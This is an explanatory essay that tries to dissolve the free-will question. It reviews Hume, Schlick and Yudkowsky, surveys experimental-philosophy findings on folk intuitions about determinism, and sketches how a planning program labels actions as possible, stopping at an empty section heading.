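# Dissolving the Question of Free Will: Open Alternatives in a Reductionist World

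## Deciding what would count as dissolving the question

Free will is the control people claim to have over their actions when they say a decision was up to them. Philosophers have argued for about two thousand years over whether anyone has it. Most of the dispute concerns causes. If earlier events and the laws of nature determine everything a person does, it is hard to see what is left for that person to decide. The dispute also concerns blame and punishment, because people usually excuse someone who could not have acted differently.

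A woman at a station café is deciding between tea and coffee. Both are on the menu, she can pay for either, and nobody is hurrying her. While she decides, it seems to her that she can order either one. This impression that you can take any of several actions is the sense of open alternatives. But her brain and the café are also in some exact physical state, which the laws of nature carry forward until she speaks. If those laws are deterministic, it was already settled before she reached the counter that she would say "coffee". LessWrong, a discussion site for people interested in reasoning, describes the conflict in much the same way: people have a sensation of many open choices, and many feel that deterministic physics contradicts it.

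Two separate ideas seem to threaten free will. Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. Reductionism about choice is the view that a full explanation of choosing needs only parts and processes that do not themselves choose, such as neurons or program steps. Either could be true without the other, since neurons might obey partly random laws, or an immaterial soul might obey strict ones. People worry that the woman could pick only one drink if determinism is true, and that if reductionism is true, there are only cells in her head and nobody to pick it. An account that addresses only one of these worries deals with half of what bothers people.

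The standard positions are mostly defined by their relation to determinism. Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist even if determinism is true, and incompatibilism denies this. Libertarianism (unrelated to the political view) adds to incompatibilism that we do have free will, so determinism must be false. Free-will sceptics hold that nobody has the kind of free will that would make them deserve blame or praise. Some argue from determinism, while others think that random events in the brain would no more give the woman this kind of free will than a coin toss would.

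We know fairly well how philosophers divide over these. In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) report a survey from late 2020. They invited 7,685 philosophers around the world, chosen from departments and publication records, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. They counted 1,758 answers on free will. The breakdown below comes from PhilPeople's results page for that question, *Free will*, which also compares the answers from a group of leading departments with those a similar group gave in 2009.

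| Accept or lean towards | All respondents, 2020 | Leading departments, 2009 | Leading departments, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compatibilism | 59.2% | 59.1% | 62.8% |
| Libertarianism | 18.8% | 13.8% | 12.8% |
| No free will | 11.2% | 12.2% | 10.0% |
| "The question is too unclear to answer" | 2.5% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| "There is no fact of the matter" | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1.1% |

Three in four of the invited philosophers did not finish the survey, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, and Bourget and Chalmers themselves warn of selection bias. They also do not treat a majority among philosophers as a guide to the truth. Still, only about 3.5% of respondents (the last two rows) declined the question because they thought something was wrong with it.

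### Three things to do with a question

A person asked "Do we have free will?" can try to answer by weighing the considerations on each side and concluding yes or no. Nearly everyone in the table has done this.

She can instead try to show that the question is confused. Perhaps the two sides mean different things by the same word, or the notion of free will contradicts itself, or the answer makes no observable difference. If she is right, the argument should stop, but it often continues.

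Or she can ask how a mind comes to raise the question. The woman in the café has the impression that tea and coffee are both open to her. An answer would explain what in her head produces that impression, and what leads people who reflect on it to find physics threatening. This is as much a task for psychology as for philosophy, and it remains however the first two efforts turn out. Even if someone proved that free will is impossible, the woman would still feel that she could order the tea, and the proof would not explain why. Dissolving a question means explaining the thinking that produces it so fully that nothing is left to answer.

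### The claim that the dispute is verbal

When philosophers have challenged the question rather than tried to answer it, they have mostly given the second response. Its ideas go back to Thomas Hobbes, who in a seventeenth-century controversy with the bishop John Bramhall took freedom to be the absence of compulsion. Bonicalzi (2024), in *Free Will*, places him first in a line of thinkers that runs through David Hume to Moritz Schlick. On Hobbes's definition, a person is free if nothing stops her from doing what she wants, even though, as he also held, she does not choose her wants. The woman in the café therefore counts as free whatever the physics, since nobody is holding her arm.

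Hume turned this into a diagnosis of the whole dispute in *Of Liberty and Necessity*. He argued that people have roughly the same mental faculties, and that free will, unlike the origin of worlds, is a matter of common experience. If they have debated it for two thousand years without result, they must be attaching different ideas to the same terms. Necessity, he argued, can mean only that similar causes are regularly followed by similar effects, and that the mind, having noticed this, infers one from the other. Both are true of human conduct. A prisoner planning an escape counts on the gaoler's obstinacy as much as on the walls. A man who leaves a purse of gold on the pavement at Charing Cross at noon may as well expect it to fly away as to find it there an hour later. Liberty can mean only "a power of acting or not acting, according to the determinations of the will". Hume called this "hypothetical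 liberty" (an ancestor of the conditional analysis of "could have done otherwise"), and he thought that everyone who is not in chains has it. He concluded that everyone already believes in both necessity and liberty, so the dispute was "merely verbal".

Thomas Reid gave the obvious reply in 1788, in *On the Liberty of Moral Agents*, where he defined liberty as "a power over the determinations of his own will". Hume's definition gives the woman the power to order whatever she decides on, and Reid's adds a power over what she decides. Even after both men have stated their terms, they still disagree about whether anyone has the larger power and whether a person needs it to be answerable for what she does. Hume could reply that the larger power does not exist, and he did think it came to nothing more than chance. But that reply takes a side on a matter of fact, which should not be necessary in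 a dispute about words.

Schlick made the charge again in his *Problems of Ethics* (1930). He was a leading figure of the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers who tried in the 1920s and 1930s to rid philosophy of untestable claims, and he thought it one of the greatest scandals of philosophy that people were still writing about free will. According to Bonicalzi, he traced the trouble to two confusions. The first is between laws passed by a parliament, which tell people what to do and threaten them if they refuse, and laws of nature, which only describe what happens, as the laws of astronomy describe how planets move. People who hear that psychological laws govern the will assume that these laws coerce them too. The second confusion is to mistake "this holds without exception" for "this is forced on me". On his account, responsibility requires freedom from compulsion, and determinism does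 not take that away. Schlick added that quantum physics would not help someone who wanted more freedom than this, because indeterminacy makes our predictions less likely to succeed without giving anyone control over the result.

The distinction between civil and natural law is sound, but confusing them probably isn't what causes the worry. Campbell (1951), in *Is Free Will A Pseudo-Problem?*, a libertarian's reply to Schlick, gives a much simpler explanation. People think that if causes run unbroken through a person's life, she could never have acted otherwise, and that this would excuse her. A reader can keep the two kinds of law separate and still believe both. Campbell also tested Schlick's account of responsibility against ordinary usage. Schlick had tied responsibility to punishment, and punishment to the improvement of future motives. This implies that a dog that runs off with its master's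 chops is morally responsible, since a beating might reform it, and that a man long dead is responsible for nothing, but hardly anyone talks that way. Bonicalzi defends Schlick against part of this objection, arguing that he needed only the theoretical possibility of identifying the person on whom the motives acted. Even so, Campbell's explanation of the worry looks better than Schlick's.

Schlick took the experience of freedom to be the sense that we would have acted differently had we willed something else. He did not think it included a sense that we could have *willed* something else with all the causes the same. He found it "incomprehensible" that anyone had used this experience to argue for indeterminism. He meant this as a dismissal, but it also shows that he had no explanation for the main psychological fact, which is that many people do go from the feeling to the argument. A theory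 of their confusion should explain why they do.

In a lecture on free will, Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined that a man in the room below could steer him with a crank, making him walk wherever the man liked. If asked whether he had been free, Wittgenstein would have answered "Of course." Bonicalzi takes him to hold that we can call such a person free or unfree, depending on which rules we adopt for using the words. That may be right about the words, but choosing how to use them doesn't explain the walker's impression that he was going where he pleased.

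Some of the dispute surely does come from loose terms, as the verbal diagnosis holds. Bonicalzi mentions a recent argument by Chalmers, who co-ran the survey, that the labels "compatibilist" and "incompatibilist" may not distinguish much while the definition of free will stays vague. Few philosophers called the question unclear, but that is not strong evidence against the diagnosis. Hume and Schlick, whom historians generally classify as compatibilists, would presumably have ticked "compatibilism", so the 59% may well include people who think the problem was verbal and that they have cleared it up. The complaint is that clearing up the words would not explain the impression.

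### Yudkowsky's standard

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, treated that explanation as the whole task. In *Dissolving the Question*, Yudkowsky (2008) starts from the old riddle of whether a tree that falls in a forest makes a sound if no one hears it. One person says yes, thinking of vibrations in the air. Another says no, thinking of the experience of hearing. A bystander points out that both expect the same result from a recorder left in the forest, so their argument is idle. Yudkowsky agrees but thinks the bystander stopped too early. The bystander has not explained why two people who agree on every observable point went on arguing, or why someone who accepts that their argument is idle can still feel a tug to ask whether the tree *really* makes a sound.

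Yudkowsky's explanation sketches how a mind might handle words. It uses a small network with a central unit for the category "sound", surrounded by units for observable facts, such as whether the air vibrated and whether anyone had an experience of hearing. The central unit lets the mind use a few of these facts to guess the rest. The outer units usually agree, but in the forest the air vibrates and no one hears it. Even with every outer unit's value known, the central unit has not settled on or off. Yudkowsky suggests that this is what having a question that no fact will answer feels like from the inside. He acknowledges that real neurobiology is far more complicated and that the network is a kind of metaphor, so the example illustrates the form of a dissolution more than it establishes one.

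He rules out explanations that only give a reason why a mistaken belief might exist. One example is that people argue over words because conceding a point once lowered our ancestors' social standing. Another is that early humans who believed in free will were more hopeful and so had more children. Neither explains how the belief itself works, so the same story could be told about a quite different belief. The network sketch explains how the mistake happens. It takes the confusion apart "into smaller pieces which are not themselves confusing": units, connections, and a value that is set or isn't.

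He sets free will as a homework problem. The student is not to argue that we have free will or that we lack it, that it is or isn't compatible with determinism, or that the notion is meaningless, and is not to offer an evolutionary story. He wants a "stack trace" of the intuitions that keep the debate going, an account of the mental steps that produce them, like the printout that shows a programmer which routine called which on the way to an error.

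### Testing the standard

Yudkowsky says that a real dissolution of the question leaves no lingering dissatisfaction, and that you will know when you are done. A nagging doubt is therefore a sign that work remains. But he concedes that people can also feel done when they aren't, most easily when they have just won an argument. This is a large concession, because every confident author on free will feels done, so the feeling is very weak evidence of success.

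Even the half he keeps needs qualifying, because an explanation should remove the question but need not remove the impression behind it. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. They still look unequal to a person who has measured them and read about the visual system, but she no longer wonders which is longer. Likewise, the woman in the café may understand everything about her brain and still find, next morning, that both drinks seem open. That would not count against the explanation.

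This kind of explanation also has limits. Explaining why a person believes there is a table in front of her does not show that there is no table, since the table is ordinarily part of the explanation. A belief's origins count against it only if we can fully explain how it arose without assuming it is true. If a purely mechanical explanation accounts for the sense of open alternatives, that sense is no longer evidence for a power like Reid's, but it does not follow that no such power exists. Reid and Campbell also argued for this power from responsibility, and explaining the feeling alone would not answer that argument.

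It makes sense, then, to replace the feeling of being finished with checks that a second person can carry out. Yudkowsky's requirements yield three.

1. Does the mechanism predict the intuition? Someone told only how the mechanism works should be able to say what a creature built that way would report, down to the details: which actions seem open to it and which don't, and whether the impression survives when, as with Wittgenstein's crank, somebody else is secretly in control. A story that would fit the opposite reports equally well has not explained these.
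2. Are its parts free of the original puzzle? No component may do any choosing of its own, or have an unexplained ability to go either way.
3. Is any question left? This means a question someone can state, and it includes questions about blame and about what "could" means, as well as those about the feeling.

Hume is a good test case because he tried to explain the feeling of freedom. In a long note to his essay, he calls it a "false sensation" of liberty. He says the necessity of an action lies in an observer's readiness to infer it from what came before, and the sense of liberty is the lack of that readiness, a looseness in passing from one idea to the next. We can usually infer what other people will do, but we often feel this looseness when we act ourselves. If someone then denies that we are free, we test the claim and seem able to will any option easily. We form a faint image of willing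 even the option we didn't choose, and we are sure we could have acted on it. To prove it, we try again and choose that option, overlooking that we now have a new motive, the wish to show that we can.

Hume's account does rather well on prediction for the middle of the eighteenth century. It implies that the same action will seem freer to the person doing it than to a spectator, which can be tested. But looseness by itself covers too much. The woman may be just as unable to infer when her train will come, and she doesn't feel that the train is up to her. To tell the two cases apart, Hume has to bring in the will, and this fails the requirement about parts, since a will that moves easily every way is very nearly the thing he set out to explain. More recent accounts try to replace it with a planning process that marks certain actions as possible and has no will among its components. A reader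 of the note can still ask whether the faint image of ordering tea could have become an order for tea on that first occasion, with everything else the same. Hume's remark about the new motive shows that the second trial isn't proof, but it doesn't answer that question.

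## Collecting the facts: what people feel and say about open options

An explanation of the café customer's impression has to start with whether it seems to her that she could have ordered tea with everything else exactly the same. Whether she actually could have is a separate question. Perhaps it seems to her only that tea and coffee are both available. Or perhaps it seems to her that she could order either one with every earlier cause held fixed. In that case her impression is partly about causes, and that part is false if determinism is true.

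### How choosing feels

Philosophers have mostly tried to settle this by consulting their own experience, and they disagree about what they find there. Campbell, the libertarian who replied to Schlick, could not help believing that the choice between two open possibilities was "quite absolutely" up to him. John Searle felt during ordinary actions that he could be doing something else at that moment, "all other conditions remaining the same". John Stuart Mill looked for this feeling and didn't find it. Whenever he pictured himself having acted otherwise, he also pictured some earlier difference, such as knowing a fact he hadn't known or having a stronger desire.

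Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2004), in *The Phenomenology of Free Will*, suspected that philosophers with theories to defend were the wrong people to ask, so they surveyed 96 introductory philosophy students who had not yet studied free will. The students imagined or recalled a tough decision after which they thought "I could have chosen otherwise", and then said what they meant. Most (62%) meant that they could have chosen otherwise only if something had been different, for instance if other considerations had occurred to them. 35% meant that they could have done so even with everything at the moment of choice the same, and 3% meant neither. Nadelhoffer, Yin and Graves, in *Folk Intuitions and the Conditional Ability to Do Otherwise*, call what the 35% meant an unconditional ability, and note that everyone in the debate agrees determinism rules it out.

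The same team asked 33 people to imagine missing a short putt in golf and thinking "I could have made that putt". Only 24% took this to mean that they could have made it under exactly the same conditions. The largest group (43%) took it to mean that they could have made it if something had been different, and another 24% that they make some putts like that and miss others.

Both surveys rely on memory or imagination, so Nahmias and colleagues also studied people as they made a choice. They gave twelve people descriptions of three apartments and asked them to think aloud while choosing one. People remarked that they liked the hardwood floors or that five miles from campus was too far, and then picked the place with the washing machine. Nobody mentioned a self that decided what their reasons had left open. Honoria Wells had found something similar in a 1927 study in which six trained observers,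 including Wells, chose between pairs of liquids over hundreds of trials. They often described a liquid as attracting them. Some felt that their reports were missing something, and after being instructed to attend closely to it, they began to report "self-activity", a notion they knew from the literature. Wells compared this to learning to see through a microscope. Nahmias and colleagues suspect that the training may have produced what the observers reported.

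Readers could easily make too much of what these people left out. Someone who reaches for a cup doesn't remark that it looks solid, and Nahmias and colleagues concede that the experience of choosing may be too familiar to notice.

Deery, Bedke and Nichols (2013), in *Phenomenal Abilities*, ran a larger set of experiments and got the opposite result. They had several complaints about the 2004 survey. Its questions were about past choices, and participants were told to think "I could have chosen otherwise" without first being asked whether they felt that way. Some questions were about tough decisions, where people may say they have no alternative only to express their commitment. Martin Luther is supposed to have said "I can do no other" when pressed to renounce his writings, but he may still have thought the decision was up to him. Finally, no one had checked that the students understood the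 phrase "exactly the same".

In the new experiments, people faced a simple choice and rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with a sentence such as "it feels like I can either choose H or choose V". Those who agreed then had a short lesson in determinism, under the neutral name "causal completeness". They were told that if we replayed the past up to the moment Barack Obama picked Joe Biden as his running mate, including everything in Obama's mind, he would pick Biden again, and that this had to happen. The researchers tested their understanding with true-or-false questions, corrected anyone who got one wrong, and dropped those who failed a second time. Finally, people rated their agreement with a statement that causal completeness conflicts with what they had reported. In most versions, the statement was that if causal completeness is true, "I couldn't really have chosen differently than I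 did".

| What people had reported | People answering | Mean agreement that determinism conflicts with it (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling able to steer a sled left or right (imagined) | 27 | 4.93 |
| Having been able to steer the other way, years ago (imagined) | 45 | 5.24 |
| Feeling able to give to either of two tree charities (imagined) | 35 | 5.60 |
| The same, with 50 cents of real money | 37 | 5.78 |
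| The same, but between trees and children with cancer | 40 | 5.85 |
| Feeling able to press either of two buttons, one of which paid a bonus | 41 | 5.34 |
| Not knowing which button paid the bonus | 38 | 2.66 |

The most secure result comes from questions asked before the lesson. Five of these versions asked people directly whether it felt as though they could take either option, and 195 of the 214 who finished them (91%) agreed. It made little difference whether the choice was real or imagined, or whether anything moral was at stake. Evidently, people who aren't philosophers also notice the sense of open alternatives.

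The ratings after the lesson are harder to interpret. Deery and colleagues take them to show that the experience itself conflicts with determinism, but two of their reviewers objected to the wording. People who have just learned that Obama's decision "had to happen" will naturally agree that they "couldn't" have chosen differently, in the sense of "couldn't" that the lesson taught them. Their original feeling may have involved another sense. Deery and colleagues reply that they worded the sled study differently, asking participants whether there was "something mistaken" about how the decision felt, and still found a conflict. That rating, 4.93, is above the scale's midpoint of 4 but is the lowest of the six ratings that concern choice.

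Deery and colleagues included the last row of the table to rule out a rival explanation. An action is epistemically open when the person deciding does not yet know whether they will take it, and some compatibilists think that people who say "I can do either" are reporting only this ignorance. Deery and colleagues argue that if this were right, people would judge the feeling to be as compatible with determinism as ignorance is. But the experiment asked about ignorance of which button paid the bonus, not ignorance of one's own coming choice. To judge that ignorance compatible with determinism, the people in the last row had only to reject the idea that determinism would have told them which button paid. The experiment therefore does little to test the epistemic explanation.

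Terry Horgan, a compatibilist, objects that people may have an experience that is consistent with determinism and then, on reflection, wrongly judge that it isn't. Deery and colleagues reply that such judgements are still evidence about the experience unless there is a reason to think people get it systematically wrong, and that a judgement can in time influence the experience itself. Both replies are fair, but every survey here measures a judgement, and the judgements changed a good deal between 2004 and 2013 as the questions changed. Probably the simplest reading is that the woman experiences both drinks as available, that her experience leaves open whether earlier causes have settled her choice, and that she fills this in only when someone asks. This doesn't explain why answers after the lesson lean clearly towards conflict rather than scattering around the middle of the scale. Something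 about learning of determinism makes people think that it conflicts with what they felt.

People don't report feeling freest when their options are evenly balanced, although libertarians such as Robert Kane treat such choices as the model of free will because the person really might go either way. In the 1980s, Malcolm Westcott asked people how free they felt in seven kinds of situation. Choosing between two important and apparently equal options got the lowest rating, while taking steps towards a long-term goal got one of the highest. One of Wells's observers described "a great feeling of impotence" until she let things go. So seeing several options as open and feeling in control of the choice must be at least partly separate. For example, a woman who much prefers coffee can see tea as a perfectly open option and feel no less free when she ignores it.

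### What people conclude about freedom and blame

A second group of experiments tests what people think would follow if determinism were true. *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?* (Knobe 2025) gives a typical example. Participants imagine a universe in which earlier events completely cause everything that happens. When Mia has a bagel for breakfast there, the chain of causes goes back to the beginning of the universe. When asked whether anyone in this universe can ever be morally responsible for anything, the overwhelming majority of people say no.

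In the best-known version of this experiment, published in 2007, Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe also described a particular man in the deterministic universe who murders his family. Most people said that he *was* responsible. Nichols and Knobe suggested that the crime arouses strong feelings, which distort people's judgement, so the abstract answer is a better guide to what they believe. It is also possible that a concrete story draws attention to the man's motives, and that people normally blame others based on their motives. The difference between the abstract and concrete answers isn't enough to show which one to trust.

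These questions also differ from questions about experience, since a person could have every power she seems to have and still not deserve blame. Deery and Nahmias, who led the two opposing studies of the feeling, later pointed out in a joint chapter, *The Experience of Free Agency* (2023), that philosophers sometimes study a person's powers of control on their own and sometimes ask whether those powers are enough for responsibility. People who answer surveys presumably vary in the same way.

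Eddy Nahmias thinks that many people who seem to be incompatibilists are objecting to bypassing, the idea that a person's beliefs, desires and deliberation play no part in causing what they do. Determinism does not imply bypassing. Even if determinism is true, the woman in the café may order coffee because she wants it, and she would have ordered tea if she had wanted tea. Nahmias, Coates and Kvaran (2007) compared two descriptions of a deterministic world, one in terms of chemical reactions in the brain and the other in terms of thoughts, desires and plans. People were much more inclined to deny free will and responsibility after the first description. Reductionism seems to have worried them more than determinism did.

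Nahmias and Murray (2010) then tested for bypassing directly by asking participants whether people in the deterministic universe would be affected by what they believe and want. Participants who said no were far more likely to say that nobody there has free will, and Nahmias and Murray concluded that much apparent incompatibilism is a response to bypassing. Some scientists similarly infer, from brain recordings taken before a decision, that conscious thought comes too late to matter. But the correlation in the survey doesn't show which judgement came first. Someone who has already decided that Mia isn't free may reject anything that makes her sound like an agent, including the claim that her beliefs matter.

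Knobe accepts the finding and disputes that it is a misunderstanding. He points to a comparison with computers. People say that in a deterministic universe a human being's actions would not depend on her beliefs and values, yet they also say that a computer's output *would* depend on its data and code. If they had simply failed to grasp what complete causation means, they should go wrong about the computer too. They also think that someone in such a universe could give in to a craving for ice cream but could not resist one. Knobe infers that people hold an extreme view of human action, on which determinism would wreck it while leaving machines in working order, and that researchers should report this view and stop rewriting their stories until it disappears. (Machines that seem to have minds are a further complication. According to Nahmias, Allen and Loveall, in *When Do Robots Have Free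 Will?*, people are readier to credit a robot with free will if they think it is conscious.)

The comparison with computers also weakens one of the safeguards in *Phenomenal Abilities*. Deery and colleagues wanted to be sure that nobody confused determinism with fatalism, the idea that things will turn out the same whatever happens first, so they asked whether Mount St Helens would have erupted without the earthquake before it. About a fifth of people got this wrong at first, and fewer than 3% still did after correction. But the question cannot identify someone who understands that an eruption depends on an earthquake and still believes that, in a deterministic universe, what *people* do would not depend on what they think.

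### Do people understand determinism at all?

Misunderstanding can also produce answers that seem to support compatibilism. People hear that every event has a complete cause but still assume that the person in the story had a slight chance of doing something else, an error researchers call intrusion. If they then say she was free, their answer isn't evidence of whether they think freedom is compatible with determinism.

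In *Freedom and Chance*, Carstensen (2021) tried to screen out both errors. In an online experiment, 158 people read about two universes each. One universe was deterministic, and the other was either "not completely caused" by the past or ran on probabilities. In each, a man decided to have French fries for lunch or to marry his girlfriend. To discourage bypassing, Carstensen stated in the deterministic story that beliefs, desires and intentions cause human decisions. People said whether free will was possible in that universe, then whether mental states had effects there and whether the man could have done otherwise.

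| Universe | "Free will is possible", all answers | Answers that passed the check | "Free will is possible", those answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 31.7% | 50 of 158 | 42.0% |
| Not completely caused | 89.3% | 46 of 66 | 89.1% |
| Probabilistic | 61.9% | 43 of 92 | 90.7% |

About two thirds of the answers on determinism failed the check, even though the story was written to prevent one of the main mistakes. Only 31 people understood both of their universes. Of these, 20 thought free will was possible in the chancy universe but not in the deterministic one, and 7 thought it was possible in both. Carstensen concludes that ordinary people are incompatibilists who don't think chance rules out free will.

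That is a reasonable summary of the 31, but they are a small part of the original sample of 158. The 50 answers on determinism that passed the check were more evenly divided than the label "incompatibilist" suggests. Two in five were yes, and the average rating was −0.5 on a scale from −3 to 3. Removing errors raised the share of yes answers by about ten points, as Nahmias would have predicted, but not enough to make compatibilism the majority view. And if Knobe is right that bypassing is part of what people believe about human action, the check discarded some of the opinions it was supposed to reveal.

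In a second experiment in the thesis, Carstensen tested whether people's views of the mind affect whether they are incompatibilist. Substance dualists hold that the mind is something beyond the body, and physicalists hold that everything is ultimately physical. The physicalists at first looked more incompatibilist, but they were also more likely to read determinism as implying bypassing. Once Carstensen corrected for that error, the two groups no longer differed, and both were incompatibilist. Carstensen, Sellmaier, Taylor and Deroy (2025) reported the same conclusion in a journal article. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, cites that article to support the idea that people ordinarily picture a free choice as a fork in the road, where a person could take either path. Views of the mind do seem to matter for whether people think they *have* free will. Forstmann and Burgmer (2018),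 in *A free will needs a free mind*, found that dualist and physicalist beliefs predict belief in free will and in determinism differently. A physicalist and a dualist could therefore agree about what free will requires but disagree about whether anyone has it.

Sam Murray, who co-wrote later work on these errors, is more sceptical. In a discussion under Knobe's post, he describes a study in which a fair number of people agreed with three claims about the same person: that it makes no sense to say he made his own choice, that he will act as he does no matter what, and that there was at least a slight chance he could have chosen not to, even given the same past and laws of nature. It is hard to see how all three could be true. Murray infers that people without philosophical training have no concept of determinism, and so no settled view about whether it threatens free will. Knobe thinks they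 have two conflicting intuitions, as philosophers do, but aren't bothered enough by the conflict to spend years on it. Murray grants that contradictory answers alone don't show which explanation is right, since people sometimes contradict themselves about things they do have a concept of. People may understand the term "free will" little better than "determinism". In *Folk Conceptions of Free Will*, a systematic review of the psychological research, Lam and Yeung (2025) still describe the term's meaning as nebulous.

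This dispute matters less than it seems to for explaining the café, because on either view people improvise their answers rather than drawing them from a worked-out theory. A good explanation should say what they improvise from and why it leads so many of them to similar answers.

### Telling people that free will is an illusion

Belief in free will may rest on the sense of open alternatives, and experiments have tested how people behave when that belief is challenged. In 2008 Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler reported that people cheated more after reading a passage that argued against free will. A year later, Baumeister, Masicampo and DeWall found that reading arguments for determinism made people less willing to help others and more aggressive, according to *Belief in Free Will* from ISSEP, a society for existential psychology.

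These findings have not held up well. Other researchers failed to reproduce the cheating result. Oliver Genschow and colleagues later combined many published and unpublished experiments in a meta-analysis and found that such passages slightly weaken people's stated belief in free will. After allowing for small samples and journals' tendency to publish positive results, they found little evidence that this changes how people behave. The reported effects on cheating and aggression therefore don't need explaining.

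These experiments also don't show that an argument can weaken the impression. They measured what people say they believe and how they act afterwards, whereas the woman's impression is about her present choice between tea and coffee. Deery and colleagues raise the possibility that argument can't change this impression, just as it can't change the Müller-Lyer illusion, but they leave the question open.

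### What a mechanism has to reproduce

The evidence gives an explanation several definite targets, and some are firmer than others.

- During a simple choice, about nine in ten people report that they can take either option. A mechanism has to deliver this for trivial choices as readily as for moral ones, and without first giving the chooser any opinion about causes.
- People who think aloud while choosing talk about the options. The mechanism should therefore work mainly on descriptions of what each action would bring, and it needn't include a picture of a self that tips the balance. The evidence here is thin, since it comes from small studies.
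- An option can seem open without being attractive, and evenly matched options make people feel less free. Whatever marks an action as available must be distinct from whatever ranks it.
- When people learn about determinism, most judge that it conflicts with what they felt. Many also conclude that their thoughts would make no difference, though they don't conclude this about a computer's data. Somewhere in the way people think about their own choices there must be a step that leads them to treat a complete set of earlier causes as a competitor to their deliberation.
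- Verdicts about responsibility change with the wording and with how vivid the case is. An explanation that predicted one fixed verdict would fit the evidence worse than one that showed why people can be pulled both ways.

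## Explaining the feeling: how a planning program marks actions as possible

Yudkowsky set the homework problem in 2008 and published his own solution, *Possibility and Could-ness*, the same year. It begins with a word game. Someone has rescued a toddler from a burning orphanage, and the reader has to explain what it means to say that the rescuer could have done otherwise, but can't use the words "could", "can", "possible", "able", "choose", "free" or "alternative". A complete record of the rescue wouldn't help, because it would contain only what happened, so Yudkowsky looks at how a planning program works.

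### Searching forward from the start

Some of the earliest artificial intelligence programs were simple planners. A programmer gives the planner a starting state, a goal state and a list of actions, each of which turns one state into another. The planner then looks for a series of actions that leads from the start to the goal. One method is forward chaining, in which the planner builds up a collection of states that it knows how to bring about:

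1. It labels every action on its list "reachable".
2. It works out what each action would lead to from the starting state, and labels those results "reachable" too.
3. It applies the actions again from the new states and labels whatever follows.
4. If the goal gets the label, it stops and outputs the actions that led there.

The planner labels an outcome possible if a chain of steps leads to it from an action already labeled possible. A driver who knows one road from San Jose to San Francisco and another from there to Berkeley knows a way from San Jose to Berkeley. Similarly, you can break a window because you can throw a rock and the rock would break it. The planner labels the actions themselves possible by default, because if it waited until it had determined which action it would take, its search would have no starting point.

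Yudkowsky argues that human brains instinctively run a search like this, and that the sense of open alternatives is how the label feels to the person whose brain applies it. A driver planning a route may not yet know whether San Francisco is on the way to anywhere useful, but she feels she could go there any time she wanted. For the woman in the café, ordering tea has the label from the start because it is an action, and having a cup of tea gets the label because it would follow from ordering one. Neither label depends on how much she likes tea or on any opinion about causes, which fits the finding that people report open options even in trivial choices.

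The account also handles the case that gave Hume trouble. The woman can't tell when her train will arrive, but nothing she could do at the counter would make it arrive, so its arrival never gets the label. Yudkowsky makes the same distinction with heart attacks. Saying that someone could have one at any moment means that it has some probability, while saying that she could have one whenever she liked would mean that it was reachable. He admits that people can easily confuse the two senses while deciding, because they also give some probability to every option they haven't yet rejected.

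A planner needs an opposite label for states it has ruled out. Yudkowsky's example is a puzzle in which the player has to cover one of three 24-square boards with 12 dominoes. She could try thousands of arrangements, but if she colours the squares alternately grey and yellow, she will see that every domino covers one of each. Only the third board has equal numbers of the two colours, so she can rule out the other two. Similarly, an inventor who knows that perpetual motion is physically impossible doesn't bother to try different arrangements of gears.

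According to Yudkowsky, people who hear that the world is deterministic take this to mean that all actions except one are impossible. A planner stops considering an action once it is labeled impossible, yet these people are still considering several actions and have labeled each one reachable. The two labels contradict each other, so it seems to them that either physics or their impression must be wrong. This would explain the conflict that people in the surveys reported after their lesson in determinism.

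Yudkowsky answers that both labels belong to the planner's description of the world. A coin that has landed but is still covered is already heads or tails, and "50% heads" describes what an observer knows. He thinks it is a mistake to treat the 50% as a property of the coin, and that people make the same mistake about possibility. He challenges readers to say which arrangement of quarks corresponds to "there are three apples on the table, and there could be four".

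One commenter answered him that a table wired to a detonator that goes off under any extra weight can't hold a fourth apple, and that this table differs physically from an ordinary one. The reply shows that "possibility is in the mind" is too simple. The wiring determines what would happen if somebody added an apple, but we choose to vary the number of apples and keep the wiring fixed. As the commenter also noticed, four apples are possible again if we allow for someone disconnecting the detonator. So whether the label is correct depends partly on the world, but the planner determines which variations it covers.

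### Why the program has to score the options it rejects

Suppose a commuter has a program that decides how she gets to work. It scores each option by how many minutes before 9:00 she would arrive, minus the cost and the expected discomfort, all in the same units. There is a 60% chance of rain, and cycling in the rain counts as 10 units of discomfort.

| Option | Minutes before 9:00 | Cost | Expected discomfort | Score | Score if rain is twice as unpleasant |
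|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 10 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Bicycle | 20 | 0 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 14 | 20 − 12 = 8 |
| Taxi | 25 | 15 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The program returns the bicycle. If she doubles the figure for the discomfort of rain, it returns the taxi. The answer changes when cycling in the rain counts as more than about 16.7. The program is deterministic, so the same figures always produce the same answer, and anyone with the code and the figures could work it out beforehand.

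Even so, the program can't choose the bicycle by evaluating only the bicycle, because a score of 14 wins only if the other scores are lower, and here they are 7 and 10. To get the 10, the program has to calculate the fare and arrival time as if she took the taxi, although nobody takes a taxi that morning. Yudkowsky makes the general point that a procedure that picks an action by its consequences has to compute the consequences of many outputs, all but one of which will turn out to be counterfactual. The program can't skip those to save computing time, because it has to compare the outputs to identify which ones are counterfactual.

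The program could reject some options with less computation. It could drop a helicopter that costs 500 without estimating the discomfort, since no flight would get her to work 500 minutes early. That is still a conclusion about what would follow if she took it. A reader raised the harder objection that efficient programs never generate most of the options. Nobody deciding how to spend an afternoon considers jumping off a cliff in a clown suit, but most people would say that they could. If "possible" meant "considered during the search", a slow, exhaustive program would have more possible actions than a fast one.

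The objection rules out defining possibility by what a search examines. Yudkowsky's rule for actions still works, because it labels an action reachable by default, and a brain could apply it whenever an action comes up, including when someone asks about it. In that case, a person's impression of what is possible during a choice would cover only the few options she is considering, while her later judgement about what she could have done would cover far more. People do seem to treat the two differently. When somebody suggests an option they had dismissed, they often reply, "Oh, I could do that, but I really can't, because…". The example comes from the computer scientist John McCarthy, who had already written a theory much like Yudkowsky's.

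### McCarthy's two stages and Drescher's choice machines

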